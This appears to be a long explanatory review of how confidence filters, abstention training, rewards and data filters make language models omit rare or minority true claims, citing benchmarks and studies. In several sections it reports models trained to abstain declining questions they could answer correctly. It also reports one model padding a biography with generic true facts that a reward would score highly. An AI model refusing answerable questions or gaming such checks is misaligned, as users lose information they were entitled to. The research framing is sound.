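The researchers, most of them at the Chinese company Tencent, looked for rare facts in web pages that a quality filter for training text had rejected. A language model compared pages that covered the same topic or mentioned the same person or event, and marked pairs with incompatible accounts. Another model turned 4,127 of these conflicts into 8,254 questions. A program then searched for independent, reputable sources for each answer, and human reviewers made the final selection, which left 1,094 questions from 402 conflicts.

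A response is complete if it gives every documented answer and nothing wrong, partial if it gives only some of them and nothing wrong, and a failure otherwise. Models are prompted to state every value they recall from reputable sources, so a habit of short answers does not explain the omissions. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the responses and agreed with human graders 90% to 93% of the time. The table shows seven of the 32 models.

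| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52% | 45% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 47% | 2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 47% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45% | 52% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44% | 50% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32% | 64% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 2% | 17% | 81% |

The best result was 52.4%. Strong models almost always recalled one account, but they left out another about half the time. For 206 questions, none of the 32 models gave every account.

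The researchers also counted how many pages in a public web collection supported each account, because most developers do not disclose their training text. When support for the less common account was one standard deviation higher, complete responses rose by 15 percentage points and partial ones fell by about as much. When the more common account had more support, failures fell by 10 points and partial responses rose by 14, but complete ones fell by 4. Wider coverage of the dominant version was thus associated with more responses that gave the fact, but not with more that noted the disagreement between sources. These are correlations, and the collection may differ from any particular model's training text.

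Reasoning before answering raised the rate of complete responses by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Sol but slightly lowered it for the two smallest Qwen3.5 models. Without reasoning, the smallest Qwen3.5 model gave Frederick Douglass's birth year as 1818 and added that some sources suggest 1817, but with reasoning it gave only 1818, as the generally accepted year.

ElephantBench tests recall without pruning any answers, and its results suggest that much of the narrowing happens before a filter runs. Pruning could then narrow the complete answers further, since frequency scoring tends to delete an account that most repeated answers omit or contradict.

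Token probability might have a similar effect. The researchers measured perplexity, which is 1 divided by the token confidence defined earlier, for text containing all the documented answers. In the four models they examined, perplexity tended to be higher, and so confidence lower, on questions where the model had left out an account. They scored the accounts together, so this does not show that the less common one had lower confidence.

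Deleting the less common account is sometimes right. One question was how many members of New Zealand's parliament voted for a marriage bill at its first reading. One website reported 78 and another 80, and no model gave both. The researchers describe this as a corrected tally, and 80 appears to be the corrected figure, so a filter that deleted 78 would have removed a mistake. They acknowledge that any of the documented accounts may come from an error in a source.

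In other cases, both accounts are defensible. Models that gave both of Mother Teresa's reported birth dates typically explained that August 27 was the date of her baptism. Many of the conflicts arise from differences in timing, definition or measurement. Across all models, 39% of responses were complete when sources had measured or estimated something differently, compared with 18% when sources directly contradicted each other.

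### The same view, asserted and attributed

Attributing a disputed claim to its sources turns it into a claim about who says it, which can get a very different score. For example, "Mother Teresa was born on August 27" contradicts the more common date, but "some sources give August 27" is compatible with it.

Suppose a model writes ten answers about whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections. Eight mention that some studies found a benefit, but only three say outright that the juice works. The claim "cranberry juice helps prevent urinary infections" scores 0.3, and "some studies have found that cranberry juice helps prevent urinary infections" scores 0.8. Pruning claims that score below 0.5 deletes the first and keeps the second.

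A model used as a checker may judge the plain assertion even more harshly. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that models wrote balanced answers to questions without a consensus, but took definite positions when asked to act as judges. On scientific debates with mixed evidence, including the cranberry question, they defaulted to "no". A model could therefore write a balanced draft and then reject one side of it when checking its own work.

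Some systems treat the two wordings differently even before scoring. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe Claimify, a Microsoft Research program that splits answers into checkable claims. Its model is instructed to drop "Technological progress should be inclusive" as unverifiable, but to keep a sentence reporting that some economists expect a regulation to double production costs at once while others predict a gradual increase. Dropping bare opinions is reasonable in a fact-checking tool. But in a pruning system that rebuilds the answer only from surviving claims, as Mohri and Hashimoto's does, those opinions would disappear without being scored.

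Attribution must also be clear to survive this step. Claimify discarded a sentence about solar power partly because it was unclear whether CNN or the writer was predicting that solar would dominate the US grid. Splitting can also remove context that an attributed view needs. In Metropolitansky and Larson's example, John Smith supports government regulation in a podcast about electric vehicles. If the claim becomes "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker may find that he opposes regulation in another field and mark the claim false.

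An attributed view is safe from pruning only if the checker judges whether someone holds it, and models sometimes judge the view itself instead. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere tested 24 models on 13,000 questions about facts and beliefs, according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). Models released since May 2024 were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief ("I believe that...") if it was false. When the false belief was attributed to someone else ("Mary believes that..."), accuracy dropped by only 1.6%. This is fairly reassuring, because "some geologists believe" is closer to the second wording.

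The checker's instructions also matter. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) tested ten open models by telling them "I believe that X" and then asking whether the user believed X. The right answer was always yes. When X was false, the models were right 48% of the time, averaged over four verbs such as "believe" and "think". Accuracy rose to 81% when the models were told not to fact-check and fell to 37% when they were told to do so. A pruning system normally asks its checker to check facts, which could make it more likely to remove attributed views. But the experiment used only first-person beliefs and statements that were clearly true or false, so it did not test minority views.

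No published experiment seems to have scored the same minority views with and without attribution and compared how many survive pruning, though one would be simple to run. The idea that attribution protects a view is therefore plausible but untested.

Attribution would also leave an imbalance. If pruning keeps the majority view as a plain statement but keeps the minority view only with "some researchers believe", the reader sees the first as fact and the second as opinion. That is fair when the evidence strongly favors the majority view, but misleading when that view is merely more common.

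### Which views answers present

How far pruning could narrow an answer on a disputed question depends on how many views the draft contains. Researchers use the term *Overton pluralism* for an answer that includes every reasonable view on a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions considered acceptable in public debate.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured this with 1,208 people in the United States, 60 questions and eight models from 2024 and 2025. Each participant answered three questions, rated how well every model's answer represented their view, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer counted as covering a viewpoint if that group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5.

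**Coverage** = viewpoints the answer represents ÷ all viewpoints found on the question

On gun control, for example, they found six viewpoints. An answer that represented only the view that laws should be stricter (held by 61% of participants) and one mixed position (5%) would have a coverage of 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. Average coverage across the models was 0.39. Even when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models represented it, coverage was only 0.69.

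The omissions did not consistently favor the majority. The researchers also weighted each viewpoint by the share of people who held it, which gives 0.66 in the gun control example. The models averaged 0.48 on this measure. Answers that represented only the largest group on each question would have averaged 0.52, and seven of the eight models scored lower. This may be because people in large groups disagree more about whether an answer represents them. On the 15 most political questions, most models covered popular views better than rare ones, but three did the opposite.

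Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared coverage of viewpoints with an earlier measure of political slant. Models whose answers people had judged more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints (a correlation of −0.41), although the comparison included only seven models. An answer can seem neutral because it leaves out minority positions, so a pruned answer might look more balanced while containing fewer views.

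Some gaps in coverage have causes other than low confidence. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, split real people's comments into separate claims and checked how many a model's answer covered. Coverage fell when the user revealed a belief, which they attribute to models' tendency to agree with users. *POW* (2025) found that most models seemed unable or unwilling to express positions of the authoritarian left or the liberal right. A study of pruning would have to compare each answer before and after deletion, because omissions like these could otherwise be mistaken for effects of pruning.

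These studies examine which views a model presents, while earlier surveys mostly examined which opinions it expresses as its own. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), for instance, compared the opinions of nine models, now long out of date, with those of US survey respondents.

Pruning may also remove both sides of a dispute. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) had three small models make scoring decisions for educational assessment and state their confidence. All three were less confident where human raters had disagreed. Claude Haiku's average confidence was 0.91 when the raters were unanimous and 0.83 when they were split, while Gemini Lite's barely changed (0.99 and 0.98). A filter that removed judgments with confidence below 0.85 would probably delete many of Claude Haiku's judgments on disputed cases, whichever side they took. The study did not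 test political or scientific disputes, but if they work the same way, pruning would leave the reader with less information but not necessarily the majority's view.

### A few famous names in ten languages

When asked who stands out in a profession, language models tend to name the same few people. Goethals and Rhue (2025), in *One world, one opinion?*, asked three models from 2023 and 2024 questions such as "Who is the greatest poet?" They varied the adjective, covered 15 professions in ten languages, and repeated each question five times, for 11,250 responses. The answers named about 2,400 different people, but a few names dominated, a pattern known as the *superstar effect*. In every profession, one person appeared in more than two-thirds of the responses. Alan Turing appeared in 96.4% of those about computer scientists, and Isaac Newton was the most frequently named mathematician in every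 language.

They measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone on a list gets equally many mentions and approaches 1 when one person gets nearly all of them. The coefficient was above 0.70 for every profession. Some differences between languages remained. Gandhi was the most frequently named political figure in most languages, but Mao Zedong led in Russian and Chinese, and Nelson Mandela led in Urdu and Bengali.

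Their counts can also be used to estimate what a frequency threshold would do. The table treats all 750 responses about a profession as repeated answers to one question and applies a threshold of 0.5.

| Profession | People named at least once | People named in at least half of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientist | 119 | 1 (Turing) |
| Leader | 260 | 2 (Gandhi, Mandela) |
| Chemist | 174 | 3 (Curie, Mendeleev, Lavoisier) |
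| Composer | 208 | 3 (Mozart, Beethoven, Bach) |
| Artist | 227 | 4 (Leonardo, Picasso, Michelangelo, van Gogh) |

The threshold would cut Grace Hopper and Ada Lovelace, who each appeared in about a third of the responses about computer scientists. A real filter would compare repeated answers from one model in one language, so it would probably keep more local names. The totals in the middle column are also slightly too high, because the program that recognized names split some of them, such as Tim Berners-Lee, in two. Still, the calculation shows how a modest threshold can reduce a long list to its few most common names.

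It is harder to say whether this counts as bias. Goethals and Rhue did not ask people the same questions, and human answers might be just as concentrated. Asking for the greatest or most famous person is also likely to produce a famous name. But being named less often does not make someone less great, so the frequency score here measures popularity in the model's answers, not error.

### Rare truths and rare falsehoods

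The best argument for pruning minority accounts is that many of them are false. Rumors, copying errors and invented details also tend to have few sources. In human checks by Zhang and colleagues, claims that most repeated answers contradicted were usually false. ElephantBench provides weaker evidence. Of the 4,127 conflicts its researchers sampled, only about a tenth produced questions that passed every check, including one for independent support for each account. The researchers also discarded conflicts for other reasons, such as duplication, so most of the rejected accounts may not have been false.

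A related defense is that less variety does not always mean less information. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that training models to be helpful makes their answers less varied, largely because it suppresses irrelevant and unhelpful content and combines material from several possible answers into one longer answer. Deleting claims can also remove irrelevant and unhelpful content, but it cannot combine answers because it only makes an answer shorter.

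Variety is also easy to inflate. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a system can raise its coverage simply by producing more views, including ones that nobody holds or can defend. It therefore pairs coverage with a second measure:

**Validity** = supported views in the answer ÷ all views in the answer

Suppose people hold five defensible views on a question, and a draft contains four of them plus four invented ones. Its coverage is 80% and its validity is 50%. If pruning removes all the invented views and two of the defensible ones, validity rises to 100% and coverage falls to 40%. Reporting only one of these numbers would make the filter look either excellent or harmful.

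Most rare claims are false, but a filter may still not be able to distinguish the false ones from the true ones. Suppose pruning removes 70% of false minority accounts. If it also removes 70% of the true ones, the confidence score measures only rarity. If it removes 15% of the true ones, the score contains real information about truth. Both filters would improve the average accuracy of the answers, so average accuracy can't be used to distinguish between them.

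Researchers could separate the two cases by comparing true and false minority accounts that have equally little support. They would have to establish the truth from primary records, because judging it by how many websites agree would assume that the majority is right. They should count independent sources as well as documents, since reprints add no evidence. Each account should appear both stated as fact and attributed to a source. To reliably detect a difference between keeping 60% and 70% of claims, the study would need about 350 claims in each group, or more if several came from the same answer.

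*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) has the closest existing design. Its 500 questions have an average of 2.2 right answers each, often because two people share a name. For example, the right answers to a question about Michael Jordan's birth year are 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for a professor. One to three documents support each right answer, and up to two others contain a planted error, such as 1998. The task is to give every right answer and no planted one. The best exact-match score with existing methods was 32.6%, and performance fell as support for the right answers became more uneven.

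That result suggests systems tend to lose true answers that have little support. But the correct answers in this test do not really compete, because they concern different people, and the errors are artificial. Wang and colleagues also tested whole answers, without scoring and deleting individual claims. A test of pruning could use real disputes that a record can settle, such as the New Zealand vote, for which *Blind Men and the Elephant* consulted the official parliamentary record.

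No record can settle a dispute over values, but researchers could check whether the people named in an attributed claim hold the view, which would catch invented positions. They would then have to decide which views are reasonable enough that losing them matters. Poole-Dayan and colleagues accept a view if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant share of the population would agree with it. A view that few people hold can therefore qualify only through its evidence. Continental drift would have had to qualify that way in the 1920s, and most geologists would have said that it did not.

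## Training models to hold back, and the cost in breadth

Training can make a model so cautious that it leaves out true claims before any filter runs. Because there is no fuller draft to compare with the answer, the loss appears only when someone compares the model with an earlier version.

### Teaching a model to answer "I don't know"

One common method is *fine-tuning*, which continues a model's training on a small set of chosen examples. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes how developers first test which questions the model can answer correctly, then train it to answer those and refuse the rest. Models get more questions wrong about obscure subjects, so more of the refusal examples are probably about those subjects. A model could learn to refuse questions about little-known architects in general, including some it would have answered correctly.

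*DeclineCraft* (2026) tested two small models that an earlier project, Trust-Align, had trained to abstain whenever the retrieved documents did not state the answer. Correct abstentions rose from 36% to 89% for one model and from 57% to 90% for the other. But the two models attempted only about 43% of the answerable questions, while every other configuration attempted at least 79%. Their accuracy fell from 49% to 23% and from 58% to 25%, largely because they declined questions that other models answered correctly. Trust-Align discourages models from answering from memory, but the benchmark accepts such answers, so this was a harsh test of the method.

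*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) comes closest to a breakdown by popularity. After fine-tuning on "I don't know", three small models answered 49% to 74% of general trivia questions but only 15% to 25% of PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. Their answers were still wrong more often on PopQA (26% to 36%) than on trivia (12% to 19%). However, the two question sets differ in more than popularity, and without each model's accuracy before training, these figures don't show how many right answers the models lost through training.

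### What a penalty for wrong answers asks of a model

PopQA is not the only test that originally let models guess without penalty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give partial credit. They proposed that each question should state a confidence threshold t, with one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know", and a deduction for errors that matches the threshold:

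**Penalty for a wrong answer** = t ÷ (1 − t)

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points from answering, which is positive only if p is above 0.75. If a model is 70% sure who designed the Ojai City Hall, answering has an expected score of −0.2, so it should decline, even though its answer would probably be right.

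Even a perfectly calibrated model that followed this rule could be biased in the sense used here. Suppose it faces 100 questions about famous people, all at 0.95 confidence, and 100 about obscure people, half at 0.9 and half at 0.7. It answers every question about famous people, getting 95 right. It also answers the 50 obscure questions at 0.9, getting 45 right, but declines the 50 at 0.7, which would have produced 35 right answers and 15 wrong ones. Retention is therefore 100% for famous people and 56% (45 of 80 right answers) for obscure ones.

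With a penalty of 3 points per error, the model is right to decline, because answering would lose 45 points on the 15 errors and gain only 35 on the 35 right answers. The confidence scores are accurate, so the bias comes from the choice of penalty. A penalty of 1 point would lower the break-even confidence to 0.5, and the model would answer every question.

A more cautious model can also give almost as many correct answers as a less cautious one. Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models from 2025 on a set of difficult factual questions. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1%, answered 24% correctly and answered 75% incorrectly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and answered 26% incorrectly. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training for caution.

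Developers can use similar scores as rewards in *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *TruthRL* (2025) found that rewarding only right answers quickly reduced abstention to almost nothing. Models kept abstaining when the reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) shows that under this scheme, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above 0.5.

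The three-way reward can also make a model abstain too often. According to *KARL* (2026), many sets of sampled answers early in training contain only errors and abstentions, so the reward favors abstaining. Once every sampled answer to a question is an abstention, they all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing more from that question and can get stuck abstaining before it has tried the right answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) derives such failures mathematically and presents them as a caveat to penalty scoring. The facts most at risk seem to be those a model has stored but seldom recalls, which are more often about obscure subjects, but neither paper analyzes popularity.

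### Stating a threshold and following it

A model told to answer only when it is more than 75% confident may not follow that instruction. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on trivia and PopQA questions with Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule in the prompt. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point.

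Moon then trained one of the models, OLMo 3 7B, to abstain below confidence thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and tested it at 0.75. It withheld 94% to 95% of the right answers whose estimated confidence was above 0.75, which it should have given under the rule. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions it answered from 1% to at least 93%. A version trained at four thresholds responded more sensibly, answering fewer questions as the threshold rose (64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75). Training also worked better on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, so the failure may be specific to one model and method.

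Larger models seem to respond more to the threshold. Moon reports that in a later test by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than a model that declined every question.

Moon also applied a threshold to the P(True) scores of an unmodified model, after recalibrating the scores on labelled questions. When the labels came from trivia and the test used PopQA, a threshold of 0.75 let through too many errors, and the result was again worse than declining every question. With the datasets swapped, the threshold was too strict. These results support the earlier inference that a threshold set on familiar subjects is too lax for obscure ones.

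### Rewards for accurate long answers

In a long answer, the reward determines how sure a model must be before it adds a claim. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a reward that was 1 if a checker found nothing in the answer that contradicted the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with ten claims scores 1 about 60% of the time, and an answer with five claims about 77% of the time. Every claim that is less than certain to pass lowers the expected reward. The training also penalized the model for drifting from its original behavior, which counteracted the pressure to make fewer claims. When the researchers set that penalty too low, the model wrote very short answers.

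Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used a gentler reward based on the share of claims that web searches supported:

**Accuracy reward** = supported claims ÷ (all claims + 1)

Adding a claim raises this reward, on average, only if the claim's chance of being supported is higher than the current reward. An answer with 20 supported claims out of 25 earns 20 ÷ 26, or 0.77, so adding a claim with a 70% chance of support would lower the reward on average. The more accurate the answer already is, the higher a new claim's chance of support has to be. To discourage true but unhelpful answers, the researchers added a bonus when another model rated the new answer above the original model's.

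The table shows results for biographies. The last two rows come from *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), in which Amatya, Setty and colleagues retrained five published methods on one small model. The studies counted claims differently, so the figures can be compared only within a study.

| Study | Training method | Supported claims per biography | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
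| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | Fine-tuning on the model's most accurate answers | 10.3 → 8.9 | 26% → 37% |
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | Accuracy reward with bonus for preferred answers | 10.3 → 14.8 | 26% → 47% |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | All-or-nothing reward | 8.8 → 8.6 | 24% → 54% |
| Amatya and colleagues | Accuracy reward with bonus, retrained | 12.0 → 10.1 | 35% → 34% |
| Amatya and colleagues | FAITH, a reward designed for short answers | 12.0 → 0.4 | 35% → 37% |

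The second and third rows are the best evidence that a model can become more accurate without leaving out much more correct information. With the all-or-nothing reward, biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but nearly all the reduction was in unsupported claims. On PopQA, the same model declined 55% of questions. Its wrong answers fell from 71% of questions to 27%, while its right answers fell only from about 20% to 18% (calculated from the reported rates). When the researchers made it guess, it was as accurate as before the training, so the training had not erased the facts it withheld.

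Amatya and colleagues' results are less encouraging. They could not fully reproduce the published results of any of the five methods, and FAITH achieved the highest share of supported claims on biographies by writing roughly one sentence per person. However, their training runs were much shorter than the published ones. An earlier run of the method in the fourth row used a tenth of the published training steps, so the result does not refute the original one.

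Rewarding length directly is not an easy fix. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a reward based on the number of claims lengthened answers again but gave the lowest accuracy of the approaches tested on three benchmarks.

None of these results separate famous people from obscure ones. The number of supported claims could also stay steady while general facts replace specific ones. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw an extreme case in an early experiment. When asked about Leon Wildes, who is best known for fighting John Lennon's deportation, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. That answer would score highly on a count of true claims, even though it contains almost nothing about Wildes.

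The checker can also teach a model to avoid true claims that few documents mention. Like the labels in the biography experiments, Amatya and colleagues' checker treats a true claim as false if it retrieves no support for it. Two people reviewed 300 of its decisions. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. A reward based on such a checker would penalize many true claims, and would probably do so more often on subjects with little documentation.

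Chen, Asai and colleagues' checker avoids part of this problem because it looks only for contradictions, so it does not penalize a true claim that no document mentions. But they also discarded training questions for which a web search returned fewer than three usable pages, which probably removed many obscure subjects.

### Confidence as a cause of abstention

If trained caution depends on a model's confidence, the weaknesses of confidence scores also affect that caution. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this link in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four answer choices each and recorded its confidence in its choices. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, declining to answer, and warned the model that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

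GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions. Wrong answers fell from 36% of questions to 13%, but right answers fell from 64% to 30%. Among the questions it still answered, accuracy rose only from 64% to 69%. The model's confidence in the first round was the best predictor of which questions it would decline, with about ten times the effect of either the question's difficulty or how easily a search could find relevant text. The model was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%.

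To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers changed the confidence of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They recorded the model's internal activity during 25 confident and 25 less confident correct answers and calculated the average difference. Adding this difference to the model's activity on new questions raised its confidence, and subtracting the difference lowered it. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest subtraction and 7.0% with the strongest addition. Over the same range, correct answers rose from about 20 to 50 per 100 questions and wrong answers from about 14 to 43 (calculated from the reported rates). In a statistical analysis, shifts in confidence accounted for about two thirds of the effect, and changes in how the model acted on a given level of confidence accounted for about a quarter.

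A model that is less confident about true claims on obscure subjects should therefore withhold more of them, even if nobody trained it to treat obscure subjects differently. This is an inference, because Kumaran and colleagues did not compare subjects by popularity. Zong and colleagues, whose earlier test encouraged caution through the prompt, found a slightly larger loss for rare facts in one model but not in another.

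Prompt wording also affects whether a model abstains. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that offering "Unknown" as an option led models to abstain on 34.5% of answerable items in one test. It attributes most of this excess abstention to *instruction tuning*, the training that teaches models to follow requests. Together with Moon's results, this suggests that confidence strongly affects which questions a model declines, and that prompt wording strongly affects how many it declines.

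### Text removed before training

Developers also discard text before training begins. They collect far more web pages than they use, and programs called *quality filters* score each page to decide whether to keep it. One type is trained to distinguish reference text, such as Wikipedia articles and books, from ordinary web pages. The more a page resembles the reference text, the higher it scores.

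A *perplexity filter* scores each page by how well a small language model trained on reference text predicts it. Perplexity is the inverse of token confidence, so a page with a token confidence of 0.05 has a perplexity of 20, and one with 0.01 has a perplexity of 100. A filter with a cutoff of 50 would keep the first page and discard the second. Both kinds of filter measure resemblance to reference text, so an accurate page written in a regional dialect could fail because of its vocabulary or grammar.

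The best-known evidence on which dialects and sources filters remove comes from older filters and may not hold for those that developers use today. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) studied a filter that deleted every page containing a word from a banned list. The filter removed about 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6% in White-aligned English. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) imitated the quality filter OpenAI had used for GPT-3 and applied it to American high school newspapers. It gave higher scores to papers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not track how factually reliable news sources were.

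Pages that quality filters reject can contain facts worth keeping. The conflicting accounts in ElephantBench, for instance, came from such pages. But much rejected text is spam or repetition, and keeping all of it could make a model worse at everything, including obscure subjects.

*It's All Training* also reports results for Baguettotron-MoE, a model trained on a very narrow selection: only text generated from chosen Wikipedia articles. It declined to answer about 59% of the subjects outside that selection that its training text mentioned by name. OLMoE, which learned from ordinary web text, declined 2%. When Baguettotron-MoE did answer about outside subjects, 62% of the claims that a checker could settle were right, compared with 82% for the chosen subjects. OLMoE got about 81% right on outside subjects. The developers selected articles directly, without a quality filter, and the two models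 differ in other ways, so these results show only what can happen when text about a subject is largely missing.

Rare facts can also be lost as the model writes, and a later filter cannot restore them. Many systems let the model choose each token only from the most likely candidates, for example the top 40. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the right token for a rare fact often falls outside that group, so the model has to pick a more common but wrong one.

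### Can a system avoid every falsehood and still cover every truth?

Computer scientists have studied the conflict between accuracy and breadth in an idealized setting, where a *language* is an infinite set of valid statements. A learner is given a collection of candidate languages but not told which one is true. It is shown examples from the true language, and after each one it must produce a valid statement that it has not been shown. The learner *generates in the limit* if it stops making errors after some finite number of examples. A *hallucination* is a statement outside the true language. A learner has *breadth* if it can produce every valid statement that it has not been shown.

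A model can easily avoid hallucinations if breadth doesn't matter. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, give the example of a model whose only output is "I am a language model". Kleinberg and Mullainathan had earlier proved that generation in the limit is possible for any countable collection of languages, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but their method lost breadth as it saw more examples. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that for most collections, a large class of models, including those that predict the next token, cannot both avoid hallucinations and keep breadth.

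For example, suppose every statement has the form "the festival took place in year y", and the years run without limit into the past and the future. The festival either began in some year and takes place every year from then on, or takes place in every year and has no first year. A cautious learner can avoid all errors by naming only years later than the earliest year in its examples. But in the second case, it will always leave out infinitely many true statements about earlier years.

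A bolder learner also names earlier years. If every example so far dates from 1900 or later, the festival may have begun in 1900, so to be sure of eventually making no errors, the learner must at some point stop naming earlier years. Then an example from 1899 arrives, and the same problem recurs with 1898. If the examples keep reaching further back, the learner has to keep withdrawing true statements, because no finite number of valid examples can show whether there was a first year.

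The difficulty disappears if the learner also sees false statements labelled as false. If the festival began in 1900, the learner will eventually see the statement about 1899 labelled false, and it can keep naming earlier years until then. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that such negative examples make accuracy and breadth compatible for any countable collection. They suggest that feedback after a model's initial training could reduce hallucinations while limiting the loss of variety. This supports training with penalties in theory, provided the feedback correctly identifies what is false.

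Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, studied learners that may keep making errors forever, but only at a limited rate. They measured breadth as *density*, roughly the share of the true language that the learner eventually produces. Earlier work showed that a learner can reach a density of one half for any countable collection of languages while making only finitely many errors. One half is the most any method can guarantee, because the learner may not repeat the examples, which can take up the other half. This is compatible with Kalavasis and colleagues' result, which concerns covering every remaining statement.

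The permitted error rate matters for larger, uncountable collections. Panigrahi and colleagues proved that for every error rate above zero, there is a collection that a learner can generate at that rate but not at any lower one. But tolerating more errors does not always increase breadth. For every density from zero to one half, they constructed a collection for which no error rate allows a greater density.

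The theorems treat all valid statements alike, so they do not predict which ones a real model will drop. A learner fails the test of breadth whether it omits every famous fact or every obscure one. The theorems also describe worst cases after unlimited examples, while a real model learns from a finite amount of text and always makes some errors.

Kalavasis and colleagues count a statement as covered if the model has any chance of producing it. A model that gave the ferry accident's lower death toll once in a million answers would cover that figure, although almost no reader would see it and a frequency threshold would delete it. The seen-once argument is more specific, because the errors it predicts are about rarely stated facts. But it does not show how many true claims about those subjects would be lost in avoiding the errors.

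## Unequal effects across groups, and what fairness requires

A filter can make answers more accurate on average and still make them worse for some groups. Researchers have studied this problem in *selective classification*, where a model sorts inputs into categories, such as chest X-rays with or without fluid around the lung, but abstains when its confidence is below a threshold. A person usually handles those cases. Pruning makes a similar decision about each claim, so much of the reasoning applies to it too.

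### How abstaining can widen a gap

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) examines five image and text datasets in which a misleading cue often points to the right answer. For example, doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube and then miss patients who have not yet been treated. The *worst group* is the one with the lowest accuracy when the classifier answers every case.

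The analysis rests on the *margin*, which combines confidence with correctness. If a classifier choosing between two categories gives its choice a probability of p:

**Confidence** = ½ × ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

**Margin** = confidence if the choice is right, or minus confidence if it is wrong

An answer with a probability of 0.9 has a confidence of 1.1, so its margin is 1.1 if it is right and −1.1 if it is wrong. On a chart of a group's margins, confident right answers lie far to the right and confident errors far to the left. A threshold of 1 removes every answer with a margin between −1 and 1. Accuracy is the share of the remaining answers that lie in the right tail.

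In an invented example, the margins of three groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and different centers.

| Center of the group's margins | Accuracy when answering everything | Accuracy with a threshold of 1 | Share of right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 96% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 82% | 45% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 18% | 22% |

The third group gets less accurate because its left tail is larger than its right one, so most of its confident answers are wrong. Jones and colleagues proved a general rule for symmetric distributions that meet a condition on the shape of their left half, as bell curves do. Raising the threshold steadily raises accuracy if at least half of a group's answers are right to begin with, and steadily lowers it otherwise.

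Real margins are not always symmetric, and the five datasets gave mixed results.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Worst group's accuracy as abstention increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photos) | Hair color | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds (photos) | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | Sometimes rose, sometimes fell |
| CheXpert-device (X-rays) | Fluid around the lung | Chest tube or other device | Sometimes rose, sometimes fell |
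| CivilComments (online comments) | Toxic or not | Mention of Christianity | Sometimes rose, sometimes fell |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Whether one sentence follows from the other | Negation words | Rose slowly |

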